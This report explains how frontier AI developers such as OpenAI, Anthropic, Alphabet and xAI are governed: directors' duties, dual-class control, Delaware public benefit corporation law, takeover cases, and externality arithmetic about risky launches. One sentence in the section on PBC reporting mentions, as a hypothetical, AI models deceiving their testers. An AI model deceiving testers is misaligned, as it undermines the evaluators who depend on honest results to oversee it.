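# Corporate governance and artificial general intelligence: directors' duties, shareholder oversight and company structures

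## How companies are governed and why very capable AI matters for it

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can replace or sue those people. It matters for artificial intelligence because private companies train nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly decide for themselves when to train a larger model, when to sell it and when to hold it back. Their decision-makers have ordinary corporate titles and work under company law that judges and legislators wrote with businesses such as railways and retailers in mind. Much of that law is Delaware's, because most of the leading American developers are incorporated there.

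### Who decides what

Shareholders put up money in return for shares. They elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document). The directors, acting together as the board, have legal authority over nearly everything else. They choose the chief executive, approve the budget and the largest contracts, and can dismiss the chief executive at any time. In practice, a board meets several times a year and leaves daily management to the company's officers (the chief executive and other senior managers).

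Before a company releases a new model, staff test it and write up the results, and then an officer usually decides whether to go ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough, although a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. A board can also reserve such decisions for itself. Shareholders don't vote on the release, but if they dislike the outcome they can elect different directors, sell their shares or, in some circumstances, go to court.

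A board's legal authority over the chief executive can be weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and Altman was back within five days.

Directors normally stand for election at an annual meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so a candidate without an opponent needs only one vote. Many large companies require more. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and the board expects anyone who falls short to offer to resign. Holders of a majority of the votes can also generally remove a Delaware director before the term ends, with or without a reason. The main exception is a company that elects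 directors in staggered groups, where shareholders need a cause such as misconduct.

In a start-up, venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which come with extra rights, and take seats on the board. Fan and Nguyen note that these investors often hold most of the votes between them, so they can replace the company's managers.

All of this makes it important who has the votes, and voting power need not be proportional to the money invested. Shares in the same class carry identical rights, but a company can issue several classes that differ in votes, in their claim on profits or in the right to name particular directors. Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes.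 Together they have a majority of the votes with only about 11% of the voting shares.

Such arrangements used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

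### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors do not have to follow shareholders' instructions between elections, but they owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company ahead of their own interests. Officers owe the same duties.

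Shareholders who sue directors over a decision they think was terrible usually lose because of the business judgment rule. Delaware judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders have to rebut that presumption with specific facts, for instance that most of the directors stood to gain personally, or that they were grossly careless in deciding. Otherwise, the court upholds the decision if it had any rational business purpose, without judging whether it was wise. If shareholders do rebut the presumption, the directors must typically prove that the transaction was entirely fair.

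The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved the sale of the company after a meeting of about two hours, relying on a short oral presentation and no valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not informed themselves and could be personally liable, even though nobody accused them of dishonesty. The next year, the state legislature let companies write into their charters that directors will not pay damages for mere carelessness. Most large companies did so, which is why serious claims against directors today nearly always allege disloyalty or bad faith.

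The rule can protect an AI developer's directors whether they release a model or delay it. Directors who study the safety tests, question the people who ran them and then approve a release are protected even if the release goes badly. So are directors who study the same tests, delay the model for business reasons and lose customers to a rival. Judges defer to directors partly because judges are poor at running businesses, and partly because shareholders chose the directors and can spread their money over many companies, so they can absorb some losses. The second reason is much less convincing when the losses fall on anyone other than shareholders.

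### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in detail, and the differences can matter a good deal when a company has based its mission or contracts on the term. For instance, OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the mission of both the nonprofit and the company is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it does not define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

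*Levels of AGI*, a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), instead ranks systems by level. It defines "competent" AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It places the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, as "emerging" AGI. The technology news outlet The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a third, financial definition, which tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

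Directors can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different definitions. Suppose a developer's model does most desk work better than the typical professional, provided that someone checks its output, and the company still runs at a loss. A director using the DeepMind ladder could reasonably say that AGI has arrived. A colleague citing OpenAI's charter could reply that a system that needs checking is hardly "highly autonomous", and that much economically valuable work is physical. On the profit test, the answer might be no for years, or it might become yes because of a popular product that no researcher would call general.

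The term "transformative AI" avoids some of this because it is defined by its consequences. It means AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The drawback for a board is that effects on that scale may become clear only after the important decisions have been made.

The state of the technology in late 2026 leaves room for these disagreements. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on its newer tasks with checkable answers. AI also writes most of the leading developers' code and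 does a growing share of their research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. But when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of them reached the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

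### Who elects the boards

The board is the first to decide whether to call a model AGI and what to do about it, so it matters who chooses the directors. Two of the six companies below are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct.

| Company | Legal form | Listing, December 2026 | Who elects the board |
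| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit's control | Not listed | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' single share has 50.1% of the votes for the other three |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Conventional Delaware corporation | Nasdaq | Class A and Class B shareholders together; Page and Brin have 52.7% of the votes |
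| Meta | Conventional corporation | Nasdaq | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes |
| Microsoft | Conventional Washington corporation | Nasdaq | Shareholders, with one vote per share and no controlling holder |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Conventional Texas corporation | Nasdaq, since June 2026 | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all voting shareholders the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes |

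OpenAI may go public before long. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman ruled out a listing that year, giving safety as a reason. The Foundation held 26% of the company's equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Its power over the board comes from special voting rights and does not depend on the size of that stake.

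According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the company's directors through a special class of stock. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company. A second special class consists of a single share, held by the seven founders' joint company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each and cannot outvote the founders' share on those matters.

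Musk's power at SpaceX comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the business as a "controlled company", a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its governance rules. Anthropic is also a controlled company. The figure for Meta comes from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a proposal by shareholders who want to end Zuckerberg's voting advantage, published by the investor network PRI.

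Microsoft is the only one of the six companies where outside investors could replace the whole board without the consent of a founder, a nonprofit or a trust. Alphabet comes closest, since neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of the votes and either could side with the other shareholders.

### Four pressures

Ordinary governance assumes that the people who choose the directors will also bear most of the consequences of the company's decisions. Anthropic argued when it introduced its trust that with very capable AI, much of the harm may fall on outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for risks, and only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic was defending its own design, and it added that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict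 in everyday decisions. The case for an unusual governance structure therefore rests on rare, extreme events.

In those events the stakes may exceed everything the company is worth, but shareholders can lose only their investment. Lichtenberg's figures put 846.8 million Anthropic shares at about 5% of the company, and Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, which values the company at about $1.4 trillion. Its shareholders together cannot lose more than that, but the company's filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No damages award could compensate for a loss of that kind, and the share price could not fully reflect it because it cannot fall below zero.

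Directors also have to understand what they are approving. They have always known less about the product than their staff, and have managed by asking questions and hiring advisers. But when a board asks whether a model is safe, it depends on officers who may want to release it, and those officers depend on researchers who increasingly use models to write code and do research. Models may eventually be better at assessing the risks than anyone in the company. The business judgment rule protects directors only if they were informed when they made a decision, and it is not obvious what "informed" would mean in that case.

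Finally, control of the company may amount to control of a very powerful technology. The trust's stock at Anthropic and the founders' share give their holders a say over who runs a company that is trying to build transformative AI, but no claim on its profits, the usual prize in a fight over a company. If such a system could do most intellectual work, whoever directs it might gain influence that no railway shareholder ever had, and an outside investor's vote would do little to check them. Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

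## Whose interests directors must serve

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately work for the financial benefit of its shareholders. They may treat employees, customers and the public generously, but only as a means to that end. Lawyers call this shareholder primacy. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the public benefit corporation partly because it loosens the rule. The two forms differ little in everyday business but much more when somebody offers to buy the company.

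### Three cases on shareholder primacy

In the oldest of the leading cases, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the company, had stopped its special dividends in 1916 although it had a surplus of about $112 million. He said the company had made too much money, and that he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and were building a rival car business, sued. The court ordered a dividend of about $19 million but let Ford go ahead with an expensive new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

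Delaware's clearest modern statement on whose interests directors must serve is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled Craigslist, a classified advertising site that charged for very few of its listings. eBay owned about 28% of the company and had started a competing site. To keep eBay from ever taking over, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy stock at a discount if someone acquires more than a set stake. They defended it as a way to preserve Craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler struck down the pill. He would not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of a for-profit company for its shareholders, though he did not object to free listings as such.

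In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, favoured a bid from Forstmann Little over one from the financier Ronald Perelman. One reason was that Forstmann had promised to support the price of Revlon's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors were "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". They could not give up part of that price to help the noteholders. Later cases apply this duty to cash sales and to other deals that hand control to a single buyer.

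### How much room this leaves for safety

In practice, an ordinary board can do a great deal for safety. According to an article in Lawfare, Delaware law usually puts shareholders' returns first, but the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. Directors only need to connect a safety measure to the company's long-run value. This is easy for an AI developer, because a dangerous product can lead to lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers and the departure of researchers who care about safety.

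Judges rarely test whether a decision is connected to shareholders' interests, and sometimes they supply the connection themselves. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), the president of the Chicago Cubs had refused to install lights for night games, allegedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed a shareholder's suit, reasoning that the state of the neighbourhood might affect attendance and the value of the ballpark.

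Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost a developer $300 million in sales, but the directors believe the delay would remove a 5% chance of a failure costing the company $10 billion. The expected saving is $500 million, so even a director who cared only about money would vote to wait. If the chance were 1%, the expected saving would be $100 million, and the delay would cost shareholders $200 million on balance. The directors could probably still defend the delay by pointing to the company's reputation, which nobody can value exactly.

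The defence fails if directors are too candid about their motives. If they record in the minutes that they expect shareholders to lose $200 million and accept this for the public's sake, they have adopted more or less the policy that Chandler rejected. The law therefore gives a public-spirited board a reason to describe its motives in commercial terms. It also protects directors least when the danger falls mostly on people outside the company, because the commercial case they can honestly make is then weakest.

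Scholars disagree about how much this matters. The law professor Lynn Stout argued in 2008 that teachers should drop *Dodge v. Ford*, because courts hardly ever enforce profit maximisation against a board that claims any business purpose. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, replied to such views in 2015 that directors may consider other interests only as a way of promoting shareholders' welfare, and that pretending otherwise hides who has the power. Both can be right, because Stout was describing what courts enforce and Strine was describing the duty directors owe. Enforcement comes closest to matching that duty when a company is sold, because a judge can compare the sale price with another figure.

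British law includes a statutory version of the Delaware compromise. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). They must also "have regard to" a list of matters that includes long-term consequences, employees and the effect on the community and environment. A British board therefore has to consider outsiders, which is optional for a Delaware board, but the goal is still shareholders' benefit and outsiders cannot sue to enforce the list. A company can also adopt other purposes, which then replace members' benefit as the goal. The larger practical difference from Delaware is that a British board facing a takeover bid generally can't use a poison pill or other blocking tactics without shareholders' approval, so it can argue against a reckless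 buyer but has little power to stop one. Section 172 also applies to Google DeepMind's British company, but that company's shareholder is Alphabet's own group.

### The public benefit corporation statute

Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as the Associated Press pointed out in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for companies that want to write good intentions into their charters. Its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*.

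**Purpose (sections 361, 362 and 364).** Ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders as such. Almost any kind of benefit qualifies, including artistic, religious and technological ones. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Share certificates must state that the company is a PBC, so that investors know.

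Section 365 requires directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter, in no set order. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors can openly say they gave up profit for the public's sake. In the example of the delayed model, they could record the $200 million loss in the minutes.

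The standard protects commercial decisions just as well. Even Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design Anthropic's structure, describe the PBC form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as one that "allows" the board to pursue the three aims together. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) similarly argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that corporate form in general gives directors discretion without directing how they use it. A charter can go further than the statute, and OpenAI's gives the mission priority in safety and security decisions.

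Directors who get the balance wrong also face little personal financial risk. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. A company can therefore excuse its directors from paying damages for it, and a successful plaintiff could usually win at most an order to stop or change what the company is doing.

**Reporting (section 366).** At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected. It has to contain:

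- the objectives that the board set
- the standards it adopted to measure progress
- factual information based on those standards
- an assessment of how well the company did

The board writes all four parts of the statement, and it doesn't have to publish them or have an outsider check them unless the charter or bylaws require it. An AI developer could choose to measure how many hospitals use its models and leave out how often those models deceived their testers. Greg Curtis runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, one of the best-known PBCs, so he is hardly an opponent of the form. He told Latsonas for *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) that it can slip into "greenwashing completely".

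**Lawsuits (section 367).** Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, as it is when the company is worth more than $100 million.

This makes a stock market listing important. Before Anthropic listed, a plaintiff would have needed 2% of the company, worth about $28 billion at the listing price. Now about 24,100 shares bought at that price are enough. OpenAI is still unlisted, and CTV News' *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* put its value at more than $850 billion, so plaintiffs there need around $17 billion worth of stock between them. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each have far more than that. Ordinary employees with shares would have to organise a very large group to reach 2%.

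Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to become an ordinary company. Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) explains that Delaware amended the law that year to make it easier for public companies to convert to PBCs. The same amendments removed the two-thirds requirement. Section 363 now only bars certain nonprofits from merging with a PBC, so a PBC can leave the form under the usual rule for charter amendments, where the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter.

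### Why outsiders cannot enforce the balance

Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the interests of people their company affects, but under section 365 they owe those people no duty. Section 367 lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests. Someone who owns no shares and thinks an AI developer has ignored public safety therefore can't ask a court to make the board reconsider. If a product injures that person, ordinary injury law may provide compensation, but the claim is about the injury and usually comes after it.

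This makes sense because nearly everyone could claim that a frontier developer's conduct affects them, and their interests conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug might sue because the company moved too slowly, and a translator who lost work might sue because it moved too fast. If directors owed a duty to both, they could be sued over any major release, and judges would end up deciding AI policy through company law.

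Only shareholders can enforce the balance, but they are also the group expected to give something up for it. A shareholder may sue on the public's behalf, and some investors and employees care about a company's mission, but most have no financial reason to pay for a lawsuit that could lower the value of their shares. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could in principle step in. However, sections 361 to 368 do not give the attorney general that role, and the office's influence over OpenAI's restructuring came largely from its authority over charities. Latsonas also notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and expects PBCs to enjoy a good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first.

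### A high bid from a reckless buyer

Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $100 and its advisers think they are worth at most $120 in the long run. A buyer offers $150 in cash for every share. It has said publicly that it would disband the safety team and release a model the developer has been holding back. The directors consider the buyer reckless.

In an ordinary Delaware company, an offer alone doesn't oblige the board to sell. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let directors keep a poison pill in place against a cash offer that had been public for about a year. But judges review takeover defences more strictly than everyday decisions. Directors have to show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. Airgas's directors had advice from bankers that the offer was too low, whereas the directors here have advice that the offer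 before them is more than generous.

Their real objection is the danger to the public, which is hard to present as a threat to shareholders who would receive $150 a share. The usual argument that safety is profitable in the long run doesn't help either, because the old shareholders have no stake in the company after a cash sale. They lose nothing if the new owner ruins its reputation or causes a disaster, except as members of the public.

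If the directors do decide to sell, and a more careful buyer offers $140, *Revlon* leaves them even less choice. They could prefer the $140 offer if the reckless buyer might fail to raise the money or regulators seemed likely to block its deal, because either would affect what shareholders actually receive. The careful buyer's more responsible handling of the technology would not be a valid reason to prefer its offer.

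A PBC's directors could reject the $150 or accept the $140 and give safety as the reason, provided they had informed themselves about the price and the buyer and had no personal conflict. A shareholder who challenged the decision would have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have made the same choice. Without a ruling on the balance, nobody can be sure how much of *Revlon* still applies to a PBC.

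The same directors could also accept the $150 bid. They might reason that the cash is certain and the harm speculative, or that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway. A court would probably defer to that decision as well. Their own shareholdings would not normally disqualify them. A director with a million shares would make $50 million more from the bid than from selling at the market price, but under section 365 owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing the competing interests.

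A refusal might not last, either. The buyer could ask shareholders to elect new directors, and investors who have just seen a 50% premium rejected may well agree. The new directors would then strike the balance for themselves. Who has the votes matters more here than the company's legal form. A founder who controls an ordinary company, as Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, can refuse to sell, because Delaware law does not require controlling shareholders to give up their shares.

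Gadinis compared the problem to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, ABC News reported in November 2026. Musk offered $54.20 a share in 2022, or about $44 billion in total. Gadinis argued that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. On this view, a public benefit corporation's charter is meant to avoid that situation.

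The comparison is good, but it makes the law sound slightly stricter than it is. Twitter's directors had no automatic duty to sell, and could have turned Musk down if they had honestly believed in a plan worth more than $54.20 a share. But they couldn't safely refuse because of their opinion of Musk. A PBC's board could have refused for that reason, or it could have weighed everything and still sold to him.

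An AI developer has already received a bid of this kind. Piedmont Exedra's report on the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describes testimony that Musk and several investors proposed to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025. They offered $97.4 billion, and OpenAI's board unanimously refused within days. The bid is a weak test of either form because the board belonged to a nonprofit, which had no shareholders who could demand the best price.

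### How xAI gave up the form

xAI, Musk's own AI company, shows how easily a developer can drop its public commitment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, the following month. In May 2024, the month in which it raised $6 billion from investors, it amended its charter again and ended that status.

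Few people knew that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation until August 2025, more than a year after the change. xAI had continued to call itself one in its court case against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. That same month, Fortune (2025) listed it alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen the public benefit form.

xAI had not promised much in the first place. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That is almost word for word the general purpose that every benefit corporation must have under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2026), and it mentions neither AI nor safety. While xAI kept the status, its directors had to consider the effect of their decisions on employees, customers and society, and the company owed its shareholders a benefit report every year, measured against an independent standard. The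 directors could also weigh the past and likely future conduct of anyone trying to buy the company, which is exactly what the board in the thought experiment wants to do. Nevada lets directors of ordinary companies consider many outside interests too. xAI's directors therefore kept much of their freedom to protect the public and lost the obligation to think about it.

Musk is only one founder, and companies sometimes move in the other direction. Veeva Systems, a software company, listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. Nevada makes it harder than Delaware does to give up benefit-corporation status. Holders of at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must agree, including classes that normally have no vote. If xAI followed that rule, its outside investors approved the change along with Musk. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated,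 would have required only the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes.

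## When shareholders gain from risks that others bear

Company law lets a board be careful, but the company's shareholders may earn more if the board isn't. The reason is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. The Delaware judge Travis Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, gives the example of a factory that can switch to a cheaper, dirtier process. The owners keep all of the savings but feel little of the smoke, which spreads over the whole community, so if left to themselves they will pollute too much.

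A government can ban a harmful process, tax it or let the people it harms sue. Lawsuits work badly against very large harms because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company owes more in damages than it owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. The rule exists for good reasons, since few people would buy shares in hundreds of companies they know little about if they could lose their house because of any one of them.

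### An early launch that pays

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $50 billion by launching a model early. The early launch adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and cost everyone else $100 trillion. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The expected harm to others is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is twice the $50 billion gain. But the shareholders can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion, and the launch is worth $49 billion to them.

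| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Gain | Loss | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's shareholders | 50 | 1 | +49 |
| Everyone, including the shareholders | 50 | 101 | −51 |

Shareholders would lose money on the launch only if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points. Society as a whole would lose from it above about 0.05 points, a threshold one hundred times lower.

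A court order for full compensation would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the shareholders lose everything. Liability deters smaller disasters much better. If the early launch instead added 10 percentage points to the chance of a $600 billion accident, the expected harm would be $60 billion. The company could pay those damages in full, so its shareholders would expect to lose $10 billion on balance and should want to wait. They would therefore reject this launch but accept the one with an expected harm of $100 billion.

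The example leaves out the benefits of an early launch to people other than shareholders. Laster notes that a company's research often helps people who never pay for it, so companies tend to do too little of it. If patients and other users gained $60 billion more from the early launch than they paid, the launch would be worth the risk overall. The example also treats shareholders purely as investors, although they would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. That might well make a founder more careful than the example implies.

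### Why an index fund might object

A fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, has a $0.49 billion share of the $49 billion. If $60 trillion of the $100 trillion in damage were lost value at other listed companies, the fund's expected loss on those holdings would be 0.1% of 1% of $60 trillion, or $0.6 billion. The fund should then oppose the launch, because it would expect to lose $0.11 billion overall.

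Several law professors have built an argument on this kind of calculation, mostly with climate change in mind. Applied to AI, it has five premises:

1. Much of the stock market belongs to diversified shareholders, investors such as index and pension funds that own a slice of nearly every company.
2. A dangerous launch can cost these investors more through their other holdings than they earn from the developer.
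3. They care about the value of the whole portfolio, and will give up profit at one company to protect it.
4. They have enough power over the developer to stop the launch.
5. The developer's directors may lawfully do as they ask.

If all five hold, diversified shareholders should restrain AI developers out of self-interest, without any help from a regulator.

There is decent evidence that ownership is diversified. According to Laster, institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the five largest held 28%.

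*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) gives an example of how an investor can gain overall from a measure that reduces the value of some of its holdings. Condon imagines that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, which lowers their share prices by 20%. BlackRock's funds lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. Using a standard economic model of climate change, Condon estimates that the cuts would spare the rest of the portfolio $9.7 billion in damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls this an oversimplification, but it shows that such an intervention could plausibly be profitable for a diversified investor.

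Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, gives a different reason for investors to look at the whole portfolio. Investors want high returns but also dislike risk. They can protect themselves against trouble at one company by owning many others, but not against a shock that hits the whole market. Gordon's example is a large bank that an activist investor is pressing to take more risk. An index fund should back the bank's cautious managers, because a failure could spread to everything else the fund owns. In the calculation above, the fund would break even on average if the catastrophe destroyed only $49 trillion of other companies' value. On Gordon's reasoning, it should still oppose the launch, because the loss would come all at once and nothing else in the portfolio would make up for it.

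Condon says shareholders can press companies by voting against directors, influencing executive pay, submitting proposals and holding private meetings. By 2019, a campaign to press large companies to cut emissions had 360 investors with $34 trillion in assets. Condon and Gordon both think the business judgment rule would protect directors who gave in to such pressure.

### What stands in the way

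The premise about power is weakest when the companies are AI developers. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) found a similar problem among 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a global share index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies where insiders own more than 20% of the shares make up 94% of that group by weight. Index funds are unlikely to outvote such owners.

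The obstacle is even greater at the leading AI developers, because only Microsoft's outside investors could replace the whole board without the consent of a founder, a nonprofit or a trust.

Shareholders with voting control are often the least diversified. Laster puts Zuckerberg's stake at 13.6% of Meta's equity, worth about $67.6 billion when the lawsuit began. A founder with the same stake in the illustrative developer would expect to gain about $6.7 billion from the early launch. Unless the founder also owned a large part of the rest of the market, they would have little reason to worry about losses on other holdings.

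In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta shareholder James McRitchie sued the company's directors for pursuing Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. He argued that because most shareholders are diversified, a duty to shareholders must be a duty to protect their whole portfolios. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that particular company, a principle he thought so basic that no earlier Delaware ruling had needed to state it.

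This means directors can't be compelled to protect the wider market, but they may still choose to. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the case, praises the discretion the ruling leaves to boards. Laster accepted that directors can consider harm to the economy, because a company that becomes a pariah won't prosper for long. But the same limit applies as before. Directors who admitted that a delay would make their own company permanently poorer, and that they were delaying to benefit index funds, would be close to the position of Craigslist's founders.

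A company that wanted to go further could change its charter. In the full opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, Laster drafts a clause under which a company would pursue "only businesses that benefit diversified equity investors". Shareholders could then ask a court to declare void any action outside that purpose. Founders with a majority of the votes would have to agree to the charter change.

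Fund managers may also have too little to gain from challenging a company. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that institutional investors spend too little on overseeing companies, because managers pay the costs and their clients get nearly all of the benefit. Suppose the manager of the illustrative fund charges 0.1% of assets a year. Stopping the launch saves the fund $110 million on average, which would raise the manager's fees by $110,000 a year. That would hardly pay for one analyst, and rival funds would get the same benefit without paying anything. Fisch (2020), in comments on *Systematic Stewardship*, doubts that anyone can say how much oversight would be enough. Gordon (2023), in a reply also called *Systematic Stewardship*, concedes that fund managers can engage with companies on these risks only to a limited depth, but maintains that investors and courts have already moved beyond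 looking at one company at a time.

The same manager usually runs many funds, and their interests may conflict. A technology fund might own 1% of the developer but only 0.2% of everything else. It would gain $0.49 billion from the launch against an expected loss of $0.12 billion, so the launch would be in its interest. Yet managers commonly vote the same way for all of their funds, and they owe duties to the investors in each. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that such conflicts, together with directors' duties to their own companies, would make the strategy ineffective. Conflicts between funds are less of a problem for pension funds because their members usually share a single pool of investments.

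The most serious doubt about the arithmetic itself is that the portfolio exposed to AI's risks also receives its gains. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD bought shares when it listed. Those stakes carry no general vote, but an index fund that owns the six companies owns part of Anthropic through them. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and much of that money will become its suppliers' revenue. The fund in the example opposes the launch by a margin of $0.11 billion, which would disappear if an early launch added just $11 billion to the value of all other listed companies.

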